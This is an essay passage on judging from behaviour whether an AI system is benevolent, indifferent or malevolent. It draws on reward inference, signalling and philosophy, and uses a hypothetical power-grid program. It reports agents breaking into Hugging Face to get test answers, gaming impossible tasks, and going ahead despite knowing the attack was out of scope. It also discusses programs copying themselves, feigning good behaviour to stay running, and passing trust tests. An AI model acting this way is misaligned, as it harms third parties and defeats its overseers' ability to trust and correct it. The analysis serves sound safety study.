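The self-defeating program sounds contrived, and people usually reject contrived hypotheses by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a precise version, which prefers pairs with lower Kolmogorov complexity (shorter descriptions).

This doesn't help much. For example, "Choose the setting with the most lit homes" describes a planner that maximises a reward for lit homes. "Choose the setting with the fewest dark homes" is just as short, and can be read as describing a planner that minimises a reward for *dark* homes. In general, reversing both the planner and the reward adds at most a couple of minus signs, and sometimes removes them.

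The proof assumes that the language for describing planners and rewards is reasonable, meaning that it can briefly express a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of something, applying a planner to a reward function, or picking the action with the highest reward. If the conversions in the proof add at most $c$ bits to a description, then every pair is within $c$ bits of its reverse. Without this assumption, one could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a million symbols, although one would already have to know the right pair to do so. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

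A preference for simplicity can still favour one pair over the other, by an amount that depends on the size of $c$. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of 10 bits would favour one pair by about 1,000 to 1. However, it could favour either pair. A language with a short word for "minimise" and none for "maximise" might favour the self-defeating program. Watching the program will not change the initial odds, whatever they are.

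The degenerate pairs are also close to the simplest possible. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it in one step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few more bits. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and $c$ is 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,050. Penalising slow computation doesn't remove the problem, since a planner that just follows the policy takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

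Up to this point, Armstrong and Mindermann have proofs, given a reasonable language. They then argue, without proving it, that the pair people would consider reasonable is a good deal *more* complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They present this as a conjecture about humans and give three arguments:

1. A reasonable account of a person has to include many details about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
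2. Opinions about what is rational vary between cultures and between individuals, and even with the order of the questions. Any particular opinion therefore seems to contain information that is not in the behaviour.
3. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to values.

These arguments show that a reasonable account is complicated, but a person's behaviour is complicated too, and perhaps nothing shorter would produce it. If a person's wants and biases produce that behaviour, the reasonable account could be the shortest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. This seems even more plausible for the grid program. If somebody built it from an optimisation routine and an objective, those two may well be its shortest description. The engineers would still have the problem of the reversed pair, because the sign flip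 doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Assuming some rationality

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as a sensible way to pursue a goal.

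The engineers can exclude the self-defeating program by assuming only that the program does better by its own standards than it would by choosing at random. Recent methods for learning from imperfect behaviour assume more. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a set of possible rewards from several people or systems that all make mistakes, but the observer has to specify in advance how far each one falls short of optimal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the system to be slightly mistaken about its task, provided that its behaviour fits some reward function close to the true one.

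Even the weak assumption is hard to justify for something as unfamiliar as the grid program. When we make it about other people, we can draw on our knowledge of ourselves and on what they tell us. For animals, we can also point out that one that reliably worked against its own hunger would starve. Testing and training don't give us a similar reason to make the assumption about programs, because they select for behaviour, and the self-defeating program behaves just like one that aims to keep the lights on and succeeds. Its maker would see the lights staying on and have no reason to discard it.

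Knowledge of how people write software is more useful. Standard optimisation software looks for the highest score, so a programmer who wanted homes lit would have to get two signs wrong to produce the self-defeating program. If each mistake occurs independently in 1 program in 100, both occur in 1 in 10,000. A programmer who wanted homes dark would need to get only one sign wrong, but would probably notice that the program was keeping them lit. This is a good reason to favour the competent program, but the engineers have to assume that a person wrote it in the usual way. A trained neural network may have no explicit instruction to maximise, and may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function.

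Even if we assume a system is rational, we also may not know what it believes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet Alice is acting rationally in both cases. An observer could learn more by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards.

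### When the observer knows the goal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict a system when the observer knows its goal but not its beliefs. They assume that the system always chooses what it expects to score best, that the observer can see the score, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the setting where the observer has watched it. The observer therefore knows much more about the system than the engineers do.

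In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. The task is to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Only types 1 and 4 have the relevant blood pressure without the drug. The table shows two sets of beliefs the AI might have, A and B. Each entry gives the outcome with treatment 0, then with treatment 1.

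| Type | Without the drug | With the drug, belief A | With the drug, belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | bad, good | bad, bad | good, bad |
| 3 | good, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| 4 | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | bad, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| Share with a good outcome | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit the records, since all the records come from patients who weren't taking the drug. They differ on types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen what happens to those patients at the new blood pressure. An AI with belief A would choose treatment 1, and an AI with belief B would choose treatment 0. An observer who had seen every record and knew exactly what the AI wanted could not tell which treatment it would choose.

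Bellot and colleagues measure this uncertainty with the *preference gap*, which is how much better the AI expects one choice to score than another. Treatment 1 has its smallest possible advantage if the AI believes that, with the drug, types 2, 3 and 5 do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1. Treatment 1 then helps 40% of patients and treatment 0 helps 80%, so the gap is −0.4. If the AI believes the opposite about those three types, treatment 0 helps 20% and treatment 1 helps everyone, so the smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 is −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's smallest possible advantage is above zero. Neither figure is, so the AI could choose either treatment. The records still narrow the possibilities a little, because without them both figures would be −1.

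Records are more useful when the new situation appears in them often. Suppose that 90% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and that among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Treatment 1 would have an advantage of at least 0.35, whatever the AI believed about the other 10%, so the observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Similarly, the engineers should be more confident about what the grid program will do in an ordinary storm than after a new power station opens.

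The predictions get worse as the assumptions get weaker. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the two minimum gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases where a patient is well by that measure, the gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, both are −1, and the records can't be used to predict what it will choose. The engineers start in this last situation, because they have no measured goal for the grid program.

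Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an AI's behaviour can show that it *believes* its decisions are fair or harmful. They count a decision as fair to a patient if the AI expects the same result as it would had the patient belonged to another group, such as another race or gender. If 40% of patients in the original group do well, the AI may believe that their chances in the other group would have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the difference could be anything from −40 to +60 percentage points. The range is always this wide and always includes zero, so behaviour can show neither that the AI means to be unfair nor that it is even close to being fair.

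A treatment harms a patient who would have done better on the default treatment. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can infer approximately what an AI believes about harm, although their introduction says that behaviour alone can't reveal this belief either. In the medical example without the drug, 40% of patients do well on treatment 0. So if treatment 0 is the default, the AI can't believe that treatment 1 harms more than 40% of patients. The true figure is 20%, since only type 3 patients do worse on treatment 1. An AI could know this figure without giving any weight to the patients' welfare.

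### What varied environments can recover

Amin and Singh address ambiguity by changing the environment and watching the agent again. In the maze, the agent goes to y if y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. The observer then knows that the agent values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

They also worked out what an experimenter could learn if able to decide where every action leads from every state. In the first of two stages, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One experiment can test every pair at once and eliminate half the states, so with 1,024 states it takes 10 experiments to find the one the agent values most and another 10 to find the one it values least.

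The second stage measures the values of the states between the best and the worst. In each of these states, the agent can stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states. If a district with half its homes lit is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best), the agent will gamble when the chance of the best state is 80% and stay when it is 60%. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so seven are enough to fix them all to within 0.01, making 27 experiments including the first stage. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

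The experimenter learns the complete reward function, except for its units and zero point. For example, the experimenter can't distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but an agent would act the same way with either set in every environment.

Less powerful experimenters can still learn a lot. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could only add or remove walls. After one maze, every method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes that a computer chose to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

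The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Feedback from one grid was enough to learn a reward that worked in both. Even unlimited feedback from the other left several possible rewards, some of which would fail in the first grid. Similarly, the power-grid engineers could learn more from one storm in which the hospital and the suburbs needed the same line than from a hundred mild storms.

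These results depend on strong assumptions. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, so it has to understand each new one. They also assume that it has a single reward function, which stays the same between experiments and doesn't value everything equally. In the 27 experiments, the experimenter has to know which states the agent distinguishes, see what it would do in all of them, and control where its actions lead. The engineers can change which lines feed the hospital, but they can't make the program choose between a half-lit city and a 70% chance of a fully lit one.

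The assumption that the agent acts optimally also rules out the sign flip. A self-defeating program would stay in the state it valued less and refuse the gambles it preferred. The experimenter would still finish in 27 experiments and measure every value to within 0.01, but on a reversed scale, with the program's most valued state recorded as its least valued.

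## Benevolence, malevolence and indifference

An experimenter who controlled every choice that the grid program faced could measure how much it valued everything. The engineers don't need all of that to decide whether it means people well. They need one number, the weight $w$ that the program gives to other people's welfare when it compares its options:

$$\text{value of an action}=g+w\,h$$

Here $g$ is what the system gains from the action by its own standards, not counting effects on others, and $h$ is what others gain. Either can be negative. A system is benevolent if $w$ is positive, malevolent if it is negative, and indifferent if it is zero. A system with a $w$ of 1 cares as much about a unit of others' welfare as about a unit of its own gain, while one with a $w$ of 0.1 is only slightly benevolent.

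The formula adapts one from *Help or Hinder*, in which Ullman, Baker and colleagues modelled how people judge one another's intentions. There, an agent's reward is another agent's expected reward times a weight, minus a penalty for acting. The weight is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The other agent's reward depends on whether it gets what it wants, which isn't always good for it. For example, a program that gives a man all the power he asks for to run a faulty heater is helping him in this sense, even though the heater may burn his house down.

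### Helping and hindering in a maze

Adults who watch a short film of moving triangles and circles readily say that one shape is helping or bullying another. Ullman and colleagues wanted to know whether people do this by spotting visual cues or by working out what plan would explain the movements.

The experiment used 24 films in which two figures, Large and Small, move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. Small tries to reach one of these, but about 40% of its moves fail. Large's moves never fail, and it can push Small around. Half of the films also include a boulder that Large can push. Twenty adults watched each film up to three different cut-off points and then to the end. Each time, they had to choose whether Large wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping Small or was hindering it.

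The researchers' model infers Large's goals from its moves by finding which goals would make those moves probable, much as the observer did with the triangle and the balloons. The penalty for moving is ten times the penalty for staying still, so Large should move only when doing so serves a goal. In one film, Large moves across both the flower and the tree, and could want either of them. Then it takes one step off and blocks Small's path. If Large had wanted the object, it would have stayed on it, so both the model and the participants switched to "hindering" at that step.

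A rival model used ten visual cues, such as how far apart the figures were and whether the distance was shrinking. The researchers fitted it to the participants' answers and then compared the correlations:

| Large's goal | Correlation of the planning model with people | Correlation of the cue model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
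| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model was slightly better on flowers and trees, but it often gave helping and hindering about equal probability when people were sure which it was. That makes sense, because pushing Small can help or hinder, depending on where Small wants to go. The cues also transferred badly. When the researchers fitted the cue model only to films without a boulder, its correlation with people's judgements on the boulder films was 0.42. The researchers also fitted the planning model to some extent, by choosing a range of weights that suited their films, but by the end of the films its most probable goal matched the participants' in 23 of 24 cases.

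People's judgments and the model's differed early on in only one kind of case. Small is already at the entrance to the flower's room when Large comes up, pushes it one step further in, and goes off to the tree. People called this helping. The model didn't, because Small was so close that a helper could have saved itself the effort by staying put. People seem to count a gesture as helping, whereas the model also requires that the help be worth the effort.

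These findings show how people attribute good and bad intentions, but not whether they do it correctly. Nobody could check the answers against what Large "really" wanted, because the researchers had drawn its path. Participants could only answer that Large didn't care about Small by naming the flower or the tree. If the engineers had a similar list of answers, and had not thought of the old transformer that the grid program is trying to keep cool, they would have to call the program helpful or hostile.

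### Useful, obedient and cooperative systems

Rain is useful to farmers but has no attitude to them. Benevolence depends on the weight $w$ behind a system's choices rather than on how useful its effects are, so a system with a $w$ of zero may still have a long record of good effects. Besides luck, this commonly happens in two ways.

Obedience can be mistaken for benevolence. Suppose the grid program keeps the hospital supplied because the hospital tops an operator's list of priority customers. If someone deletes that line by mistake, an obedient program will let the hospital lose power in the next storm, while a benevolent one would keep it supplied, or at least be reluctant to stop. An engineer who has only seen the program follow sensible instructions can't tell whether it is obedient or benevolent.

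The other is self-interested cooperation. Adam Smith pointed out in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the butcher sells us meat out of self-interest, not benevolence. If the grid program stabilises the neighbouring utility's lines because a collapse there would spread to its own, the neighbours benefit as long as the lines remain connected. An engineer could learn more by watching what the program does after someone disconnects them.

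Harm and malevolence can likewise occur separately. A forgotten script that cuts power to a hospital every February 29 because of a calendar error does harm without intending it. A program that wanted to leave everyone without power but controlled no switches would be malevolent but unable to do harm.

### What one choice can show

To learn about the weight itself, an observer needs to see what the system gives up. Assume for now that it understands the effects of its actions, that doing nothing is worth 0, and that its gains and other people's are in the same units. Then each choice puts a limit on $w$:

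| What the system does | When this beats doing nothing | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 2 to give others 5 | $-2+5w>0$ | $w$ is above 0.4 |
| Pays 2 to cost others 5 | $-2-5w>0$ | $w$ is below −0.4 |
| Gains 3 and costs others 5 | $3-5w>0$ | $w$ is below 0.6 |

A system's willingness to give up something of its own to help others is evidence of benevolence, and its willingness to do so to harm them is evidence of malevolence. Harm that benefits the system is harder to interpret. A system that takes 3 for itself and leaves everyone else 5 worse off could have a $w$ of −1 and enjoy the damage, a $w$ of 0 and not care, or even a $w$ of 0.5 and mildly regret it, since $3 - 0.5 \times 5$ is still positive. Most of the harm people do each other also comes from pursuing some gain of their own. A man who drives too fast because he is late for work endangers pedestrians, but we don't usually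 conclude that he wants to hurt them.

Refusals also help to estimate $w$. If a system gives up 2 so that others gain 5, but won't give up 2 so that they gain 3, its $w$ is between 0.4 and about 0.67.

The engineers will struggle with the units. Suppose they have established that the grid program tries to keep the old transformer cool. One night it lets the transformer overheat by ten degrees so that the hospital can keep its lights on. How many degrees is a patient worth? They have no idea, so they can't say how large $w$ is. But if the program paid anything at all for the patients' sake, $w$ must be above zero whatever the units are. The sign of the weight is also the part that the engineers most want to know. (They still have to assume that the program is trying to do well by its own standards, because of the sign flip.)

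A program may also have different weights for different places. If it cared about the hospital, disliked the warehouse district and was indifferent to the suburbs, a single $w$ would average the three attitudes and describe none of them.

### False beliefs and expected repayment

Suppose the program shuts down a line because its sensors report a fire risk. It loses 2 by doing so and expects to spare the people nearby a loss of 5. The sensors are wrong, and the people lose 5 because they have no power. An engineer who looks only at what happened will conclude that $w$ is below −0.4, but given what the program believed, $w$ is above 0.4. The planning model in *Help or Hinder* would lead to the same mistake, since it assumes that agents know what their actions will do. That assumption was reasonable in the experiment, where the researchers told participants that both figures knew the whole maze,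 but nobody has told the engineers what the grid program knows.

Expecting a favour in return causes the opposite error. Suppose the program gives up 2 so that a neighbouring utility gains 5, and sees an even chance that the utility will later return the favour with something worth 6. The expected return is 3, so the program gains 1 overall. It will help whenever $1+5w>0$, or $w>-0.2$, so even a slightly malevolent program could help.

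Apparent spite can have the same explanation. If the program gives up 2 to black out a factory that has been disconnecting its sensors, it may expect the factory to leave the sensors alone in future. To an outside observer, the program seems to be accepting a loss to hurt the factory.

Help that nobody could repay is therefore better evidence than help that someone could, and so is help that nobody was likely to notice. But it is hard to be sure that there is no repayment, because the engineers may be the ones making it. If they leave the program running because it saved the hospital, it has had its 3 back. (A program that behaves well *in order* to be left running is the extreme case, and needs its own treatment.)

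### Why self-protection and resource-gathering tell us so little

In his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities, and resist attempts to change their goals. One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Once it is capable enough, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and called it *instrumental convergence*, because systems with many different goals would converge on the same behaviour as a means to achieve them.

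A toy calculation shows why one might expect this. Suppose there are four possible futures, and somebody switches the grid program off in only one of them. If the program's goal ranks the futures at random, there is a 3/4 chance that it ranks highest a future in which the program keeps running. With a hundred futures, and still only one in which the program is switched off, the chance is 99%. Real goals aren't random, and the goal of a program designed to shut down after the storm season would rank different futures highest, so this doesn't prove that any particular system will protect itself. It does show how a system could come to do so without anyone giving it a wish to survive.

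Now suppose the engineers find that the program has copied itself onto a machine in a second control room. It has a reason to make a backup whether it wants to keep people's lights on, cares only about transformers, or wants to put the whole region in the dark next winter. If each of these three programs had a 60% probability of copying itself, the likelihood ratio between any two of them would be 1. The engineers have learned something about the program's abilities, and perhaps that it has goals, but not whether it means well.

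They may still be right to be alarmed, because an indifferent program that needs all the power can do as much damage as a malevolent one.

The more harm the program does for a given gain, the lower the upper limit on $w$. If it gains 3 while others lose 5, $w$ must be below 0.6. If others lose 300, $w$ must be below 0.01. So the engineers learn almost nothing about $w$ if the program takes spare capacity that nobody was using, but they can rule out all but negligible benevolence if it takes the hospital's capacity for a trivial gain. The amount of harm alone can't show that the program is malevolent rather than indifferent, because the limit never falls below zero. For that, they need to see harm that leaves the program worse off or gains it nothing, such as a program that already has all the power it can use and keeps cutting off a suburb. Even then, they might have missed what it was gaining.

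### Does greater intelligence bring better morals?

Some people might consider this assessment unnecessary, because they think a program clever enough to run a grid is surely clever enough to see that it shouldn't hurt people.

Bostrom argued against this in the same paper. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He allowed some exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent.

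The best argument for it is that working out how to get something is different from wanting it. The planners' optimisation software was as good at finding the most outages as the fewest, and better storm forecasts would make the grid program better at causing either. David Hume held a similar general view in the eighteenth century, that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but reason can't produce the desire itself. To avoid depending on Hume, Bostrom pointed out that even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a designer could still give a system other desires strong enough to outweigh that motivation.

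The best argument on the other side goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended a version of it in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Put in terms of an AI, it runs roughly like this:

1. A good enough reasoner will notice that it is one of many beings whose lives can go well or badly.
2. It will see that its own good isn't more important than theirs just because it is its own.
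3. So it will see that it has a reason to promote their good as well.
4. A rational being acts on the reasons it sees.

Critics sometimes underrate this argument. People who learn to reason for practical purposes also come to accept conclusions they have no practical use for, as in mathematics, and ethics could be similar. If so, a very capable reasoner might find moral truths even if its makers had none in mind.

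The problem is mostly in step 4. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system can have plenty of that while ignoring moral reasons. A system that sees a reason to spare the hospital and ignores it may be irrational in some sense, but it would run the grid just as well. If intelligence is the capacity to bring about chosen outcomes, the orthogonality thesis looks right as a claim about what is *possible*.

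The engineers, however, want to know what is probable, and the thesis doesn't help them with that. Intelligence and goodwill might often occur together for reasons unrelated to moral insight. For instance, most people who write capable software want it to be useful to somebody. Accepting the thesis also gives no reason to treat the program's intelligence as a bad sign. On its own, its intelligence should barely change the engineers' estimate of how likely it is to be benevolent.

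### Hume's four hypotheses

Hume also considered a much larger version of the engineers' problem in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779 after his death. Three characters discuss what we can learn about God by looking at the world. In Part XI, the sceptical character, Philo, lists four hypotheses about the causes of the universe. They may be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, some good and others malicious, or neither good nor malicious.

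Philo argues that the world's mixture of happiness and misery is not what we would expect from perfect goodness or perfect malice. If good and malicious powers were fighting over the world, we would expect signs of the struggle, but the laws of nature are steady and uniform. That leaves indifference, which he thinks is by far the most probable. The source of things, he says, "has no more regard to good above ill, than to heat above cold".

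We can apply the same reasoning to the grid program. Suppose that in 60 of the last 100 storms, fewer people lost power than would have under the old script, and in the other 40, more did. A perfectly benevolent program with full control would hardly ever do worse than the script, and a perfectly malevolent one would hardly ever do better. Two programs with opposite aims would probably keep undoing each other's switching, but the engineers have seen no sign of that. A program whose only goal is to protect its transformers would help people in some storms and hurt them in others, which fits the mixed results.

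The weak point is the word "perfectly". Another character, Cleanthes, has already suggested that a benevolence "limited by necessity" might produce a world like ours. A program with a $w$ of 0.5, eight switches and a bad weather forecast could easily have a record of 60 to 40. Philo answers that limited goodness may be *compatible* with the facts, but that nobody could infer it from them. He compares the world to a badly planned house, full of noise, darkness and awkward stairs. A visitor who already knew that the architect was excellent might suppose that some obstacle had interfered, but one who had only the house to go on would never guess it.

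He is right about that, but the same is true of indifference if it would produce a mixed record about as often as limited goodwill would.

Unlike Philo, the engineers can pick out the occasions when the program had a free choice. Suppose there were ten storms in which two settings would have been equally good for the transformers, but one would have kept more homes lit. An indifferent program has no reason to prefer that setting and would choose it about half the time. A benevolent program might choose it 95% of the time, allowing for mistakes. If the program chose it in all ten storms, the likelihood ratio in favour of benevolence is about 600. This holds only if the two settings really are equal by the program's standards. If dark homes also damage some piece of equipment that it values, an indifferent program would choose the same way.

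### The evil-god challenge

Philo dismissed perfect malice as quickly as perfect goodness. Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, asked why belief in a perfectly good god should be much more reasonable than belief in a perfectly evil one. Most people think an evil god is absurd because the world contains far too much love, laughter and beauty for such a being to have made it. If so, the amount of suffering should count just as heavily against a good god.

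Believers can explain suffering by saying, for example, that a good god might allow people to do wrong because they need free will to be truly good. Someone who believed in the evil god could reply that he allows people to do good because they need free will to be truly wicked. They could add that he gives us health so that we will miss it when we lose it, and children so that we will worry about them. Collins defends Law's argument in *The evil-god challenge* by reversing other explanations in the same way.

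Law's argument requires belief in an evil god to be unreasonable, which everybody seemed to accept, and he supports this with the amount of good in the world. In *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018), Hendricks argues that this support fails. Sceptical theists hold that we cannot judge what reasons a god might have for allowing suffering. If so, we also cannot judge what reasons an evil god might have for allowing happiness. Law's case against the evil god would then fail, and so would the case against a good god that he built on it.

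This answers Law's argument as stated, but anyone who accepts it can't use the goodness of the world as evidence against an evil god, so they need some other reason for preferring the good one. Richard Swinburne offers one when he argues that a being who knew everything, and was free of any irrational influence, would know what was good and therefore do it. But this is the same as step 4 of the argument about intelligence and morals, and someone who rejects that step for AI systems can't very well rely on it for gods.

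Two engineers could have the same disagreement about the grid program. One might suppose that every blackout prevented something worse, and the other that every rescue was meant to make the city depend on the program before a much larger blackout. But they are better placed than the theologians, because they know something about why people write software and how often they write it to do harm. They can also ask each other for dates, such as the winter by which the city would regret its trust if the program were malevolent.

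### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion is a rare case in which people first had to judge unknown agents by their effects and could later read some of what the agents had written. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that the agents had accessed some of its internal datasets and obtained several credentials, but it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It referred to an "attacker" and an "adversary", and had reported the matter to law enforcement. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also referred to "the attacker's agents", as if someone had sent them.

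That was a sensible guess, since most break-ins have a burglar. But the evidence showed little about the intruder's attitude to Hugging Face. The intruder took something it apparently wanted and harmed the company by doing so. This is the case in which an agent gains 3 and others lose 5, and it puts only an upper limit on $w$. The intruder also left the public models untouched, which is slightly more informative. If a malevolent intruder would have left them alone with a probability of 0.3, and one that merely wanted information would have done so with a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 3 against malevolence. Those probabilities are guesses, and a malevolent intruder might have been waiting to sabotage the models later.

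When OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own, it explained that it had been testing their hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and said they had broken in to get the answers. No one had sent them to Hugging Face, and they weren't being obedient either. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

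METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came to a somewhat different view of the motive. It concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring software worked, and that stealing answers was less important. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, which included the agents' *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes to itself while deciding what to do.

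Part of the evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring software, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in getting shared equipment or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and for around 60 the main one was learning about the scoring. METR's published list of motives doesn't include hurting Hugging Face.

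METR cautions against relying heavily on this sorting, because AI agents did it and the investigators had no time to check it closely. The investigators also noticed that these AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so the results may be too charitable to the agents. Still, the published motives fit indifference to Hugging Face much better than malice. The company had something the agents thought might be useful, much as the warehouse district has electricity.

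The transcripts also provide evidence on whether seeing a moral reason is enough to make an agent act on it. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but METR found that this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued, thinking "However task impossible, peers doing it." But one agent refused to take part, and another refused permission to email a researcher from an account that the agents had no right to use. A third wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest of the attack. That agent gave up very little by holding back, so its restraint is consistent with a small positive weight on the company's interests, or with following a learned rule.

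The same agents could look generous toward each other. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the rest, which seems like giving up 2 so that others gain 5. But many of them believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to see. If such an agent was giving up only 0.1 to give the others 5, the choice shows only that $w$ was above 0.02, which takes little generosity. One agent that had a lot of its budget left hesitated, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which still hoped to pass, called off its experiment because it would reveal too little to justify the risk to its own task.

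The agents may also have acted without goodwill. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and the agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions. METR didn't investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope, which also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. An observer would need to know that to lower the upper limit on how much the agents cared about anyone at Hugging Face.

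## When the system may be choosing what observers see

So far the engineers have treated each of the grid program's choices as a choice about the grid. If the program knows they are watching, it may also be choosing its actions to influence what they believe. For example, it may keep the hospital supplied so that the engineers leave the program running.

Employers face this problem because job applicants, unlike the storms that weather forecasters track, can change their behavior when they know they are being judged. Economists have worked out when an employer can still learn something about an applicant.

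### Signals that separate

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can't tell which applicants would produce 1 for the firm and which would produce 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to anyone with less. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 in money and effort, and the more productive ones 1/2. The table shows an applicant's pay minus the cost of the education.

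| Education the employer asks for | Less productive applicant | More productive applicant | Who gets the education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 units | 1.2 | 1.6 | Both |
| 1.5 units | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 units | −0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

An applicant who skips the education keeps 1, so education is worth getting only if it leaves the applicant with more than 1. With any requirement between 1 and 2 units, the employer can tell which group each applicant belongs to. If the requirement is below 1 unit, everyone meets it and the employer learns nothing. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

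Economists say that the types *separate* when they behave differently and *pool* when they behave alike. The textbook chapter *Signalling* gives a similar example in which either outcome can be stable, and nobody gets an education when the types pool.

Keeping the hospital supplied is like the requirement of 0.8 units. It costs a hostile program very little, and the engineers might switch off any program that didn't do it, so every type has a reason to do it. ("Hostile" here means that the program would sooner or later harm people to get what it wants, whether out of malevolence or indifference.)

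To tell the types apart, the engineers need a test that a hostile program would lose too much by passing. Suppose they take away the program's access to the main switches and watch whether it tries to get it back. Staying in operation is worth 10 to any program. Without the switches, a benevolent program loses 2 because it can help less, and a program planning a winter blackout loses 20. The benevolent program would accept the loss, and the hostile one would try to regain access.

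This test works only if the engineers have guessed correctly what a hostile program wants. If a hostile program has another way to cause the blackout, it might also lose only 2 without the switches, and so would accept losing them. The test also can't distinguish benevolence from harmless indifference, since a program that only wants to keep the transformers cool may not need the main switches either.

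Political scientists have studied the same problem between countries that distrust each other. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy countries can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a debate in which some scholars think countries must always assume the worst of each other, while others think a peaceful country can find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believable but not so much that it is too risky to make.

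There may be no such gesture for the grid program. Suppose the engineers' trust is worth 10 to a benevolent program but 1,000 to a hostile one, which could use it to take over the grid. If a gesture requires either program to give up something worth 50, only the hostile one will make it. The engineers would then be wrong to find the sacrifice reassuring.

### A hundred good trials

Now suppose the engineers have no separating test and can only watch. They think the program is one of three types, each equally likely at first. A benevolent program always behaves well. A hostile, patient program does too, because it is waiting for a better moment. A hostile, careless program misbehaves in 5% of trials, where a trial is any occasion when it could misbehave and the engineers would see it.

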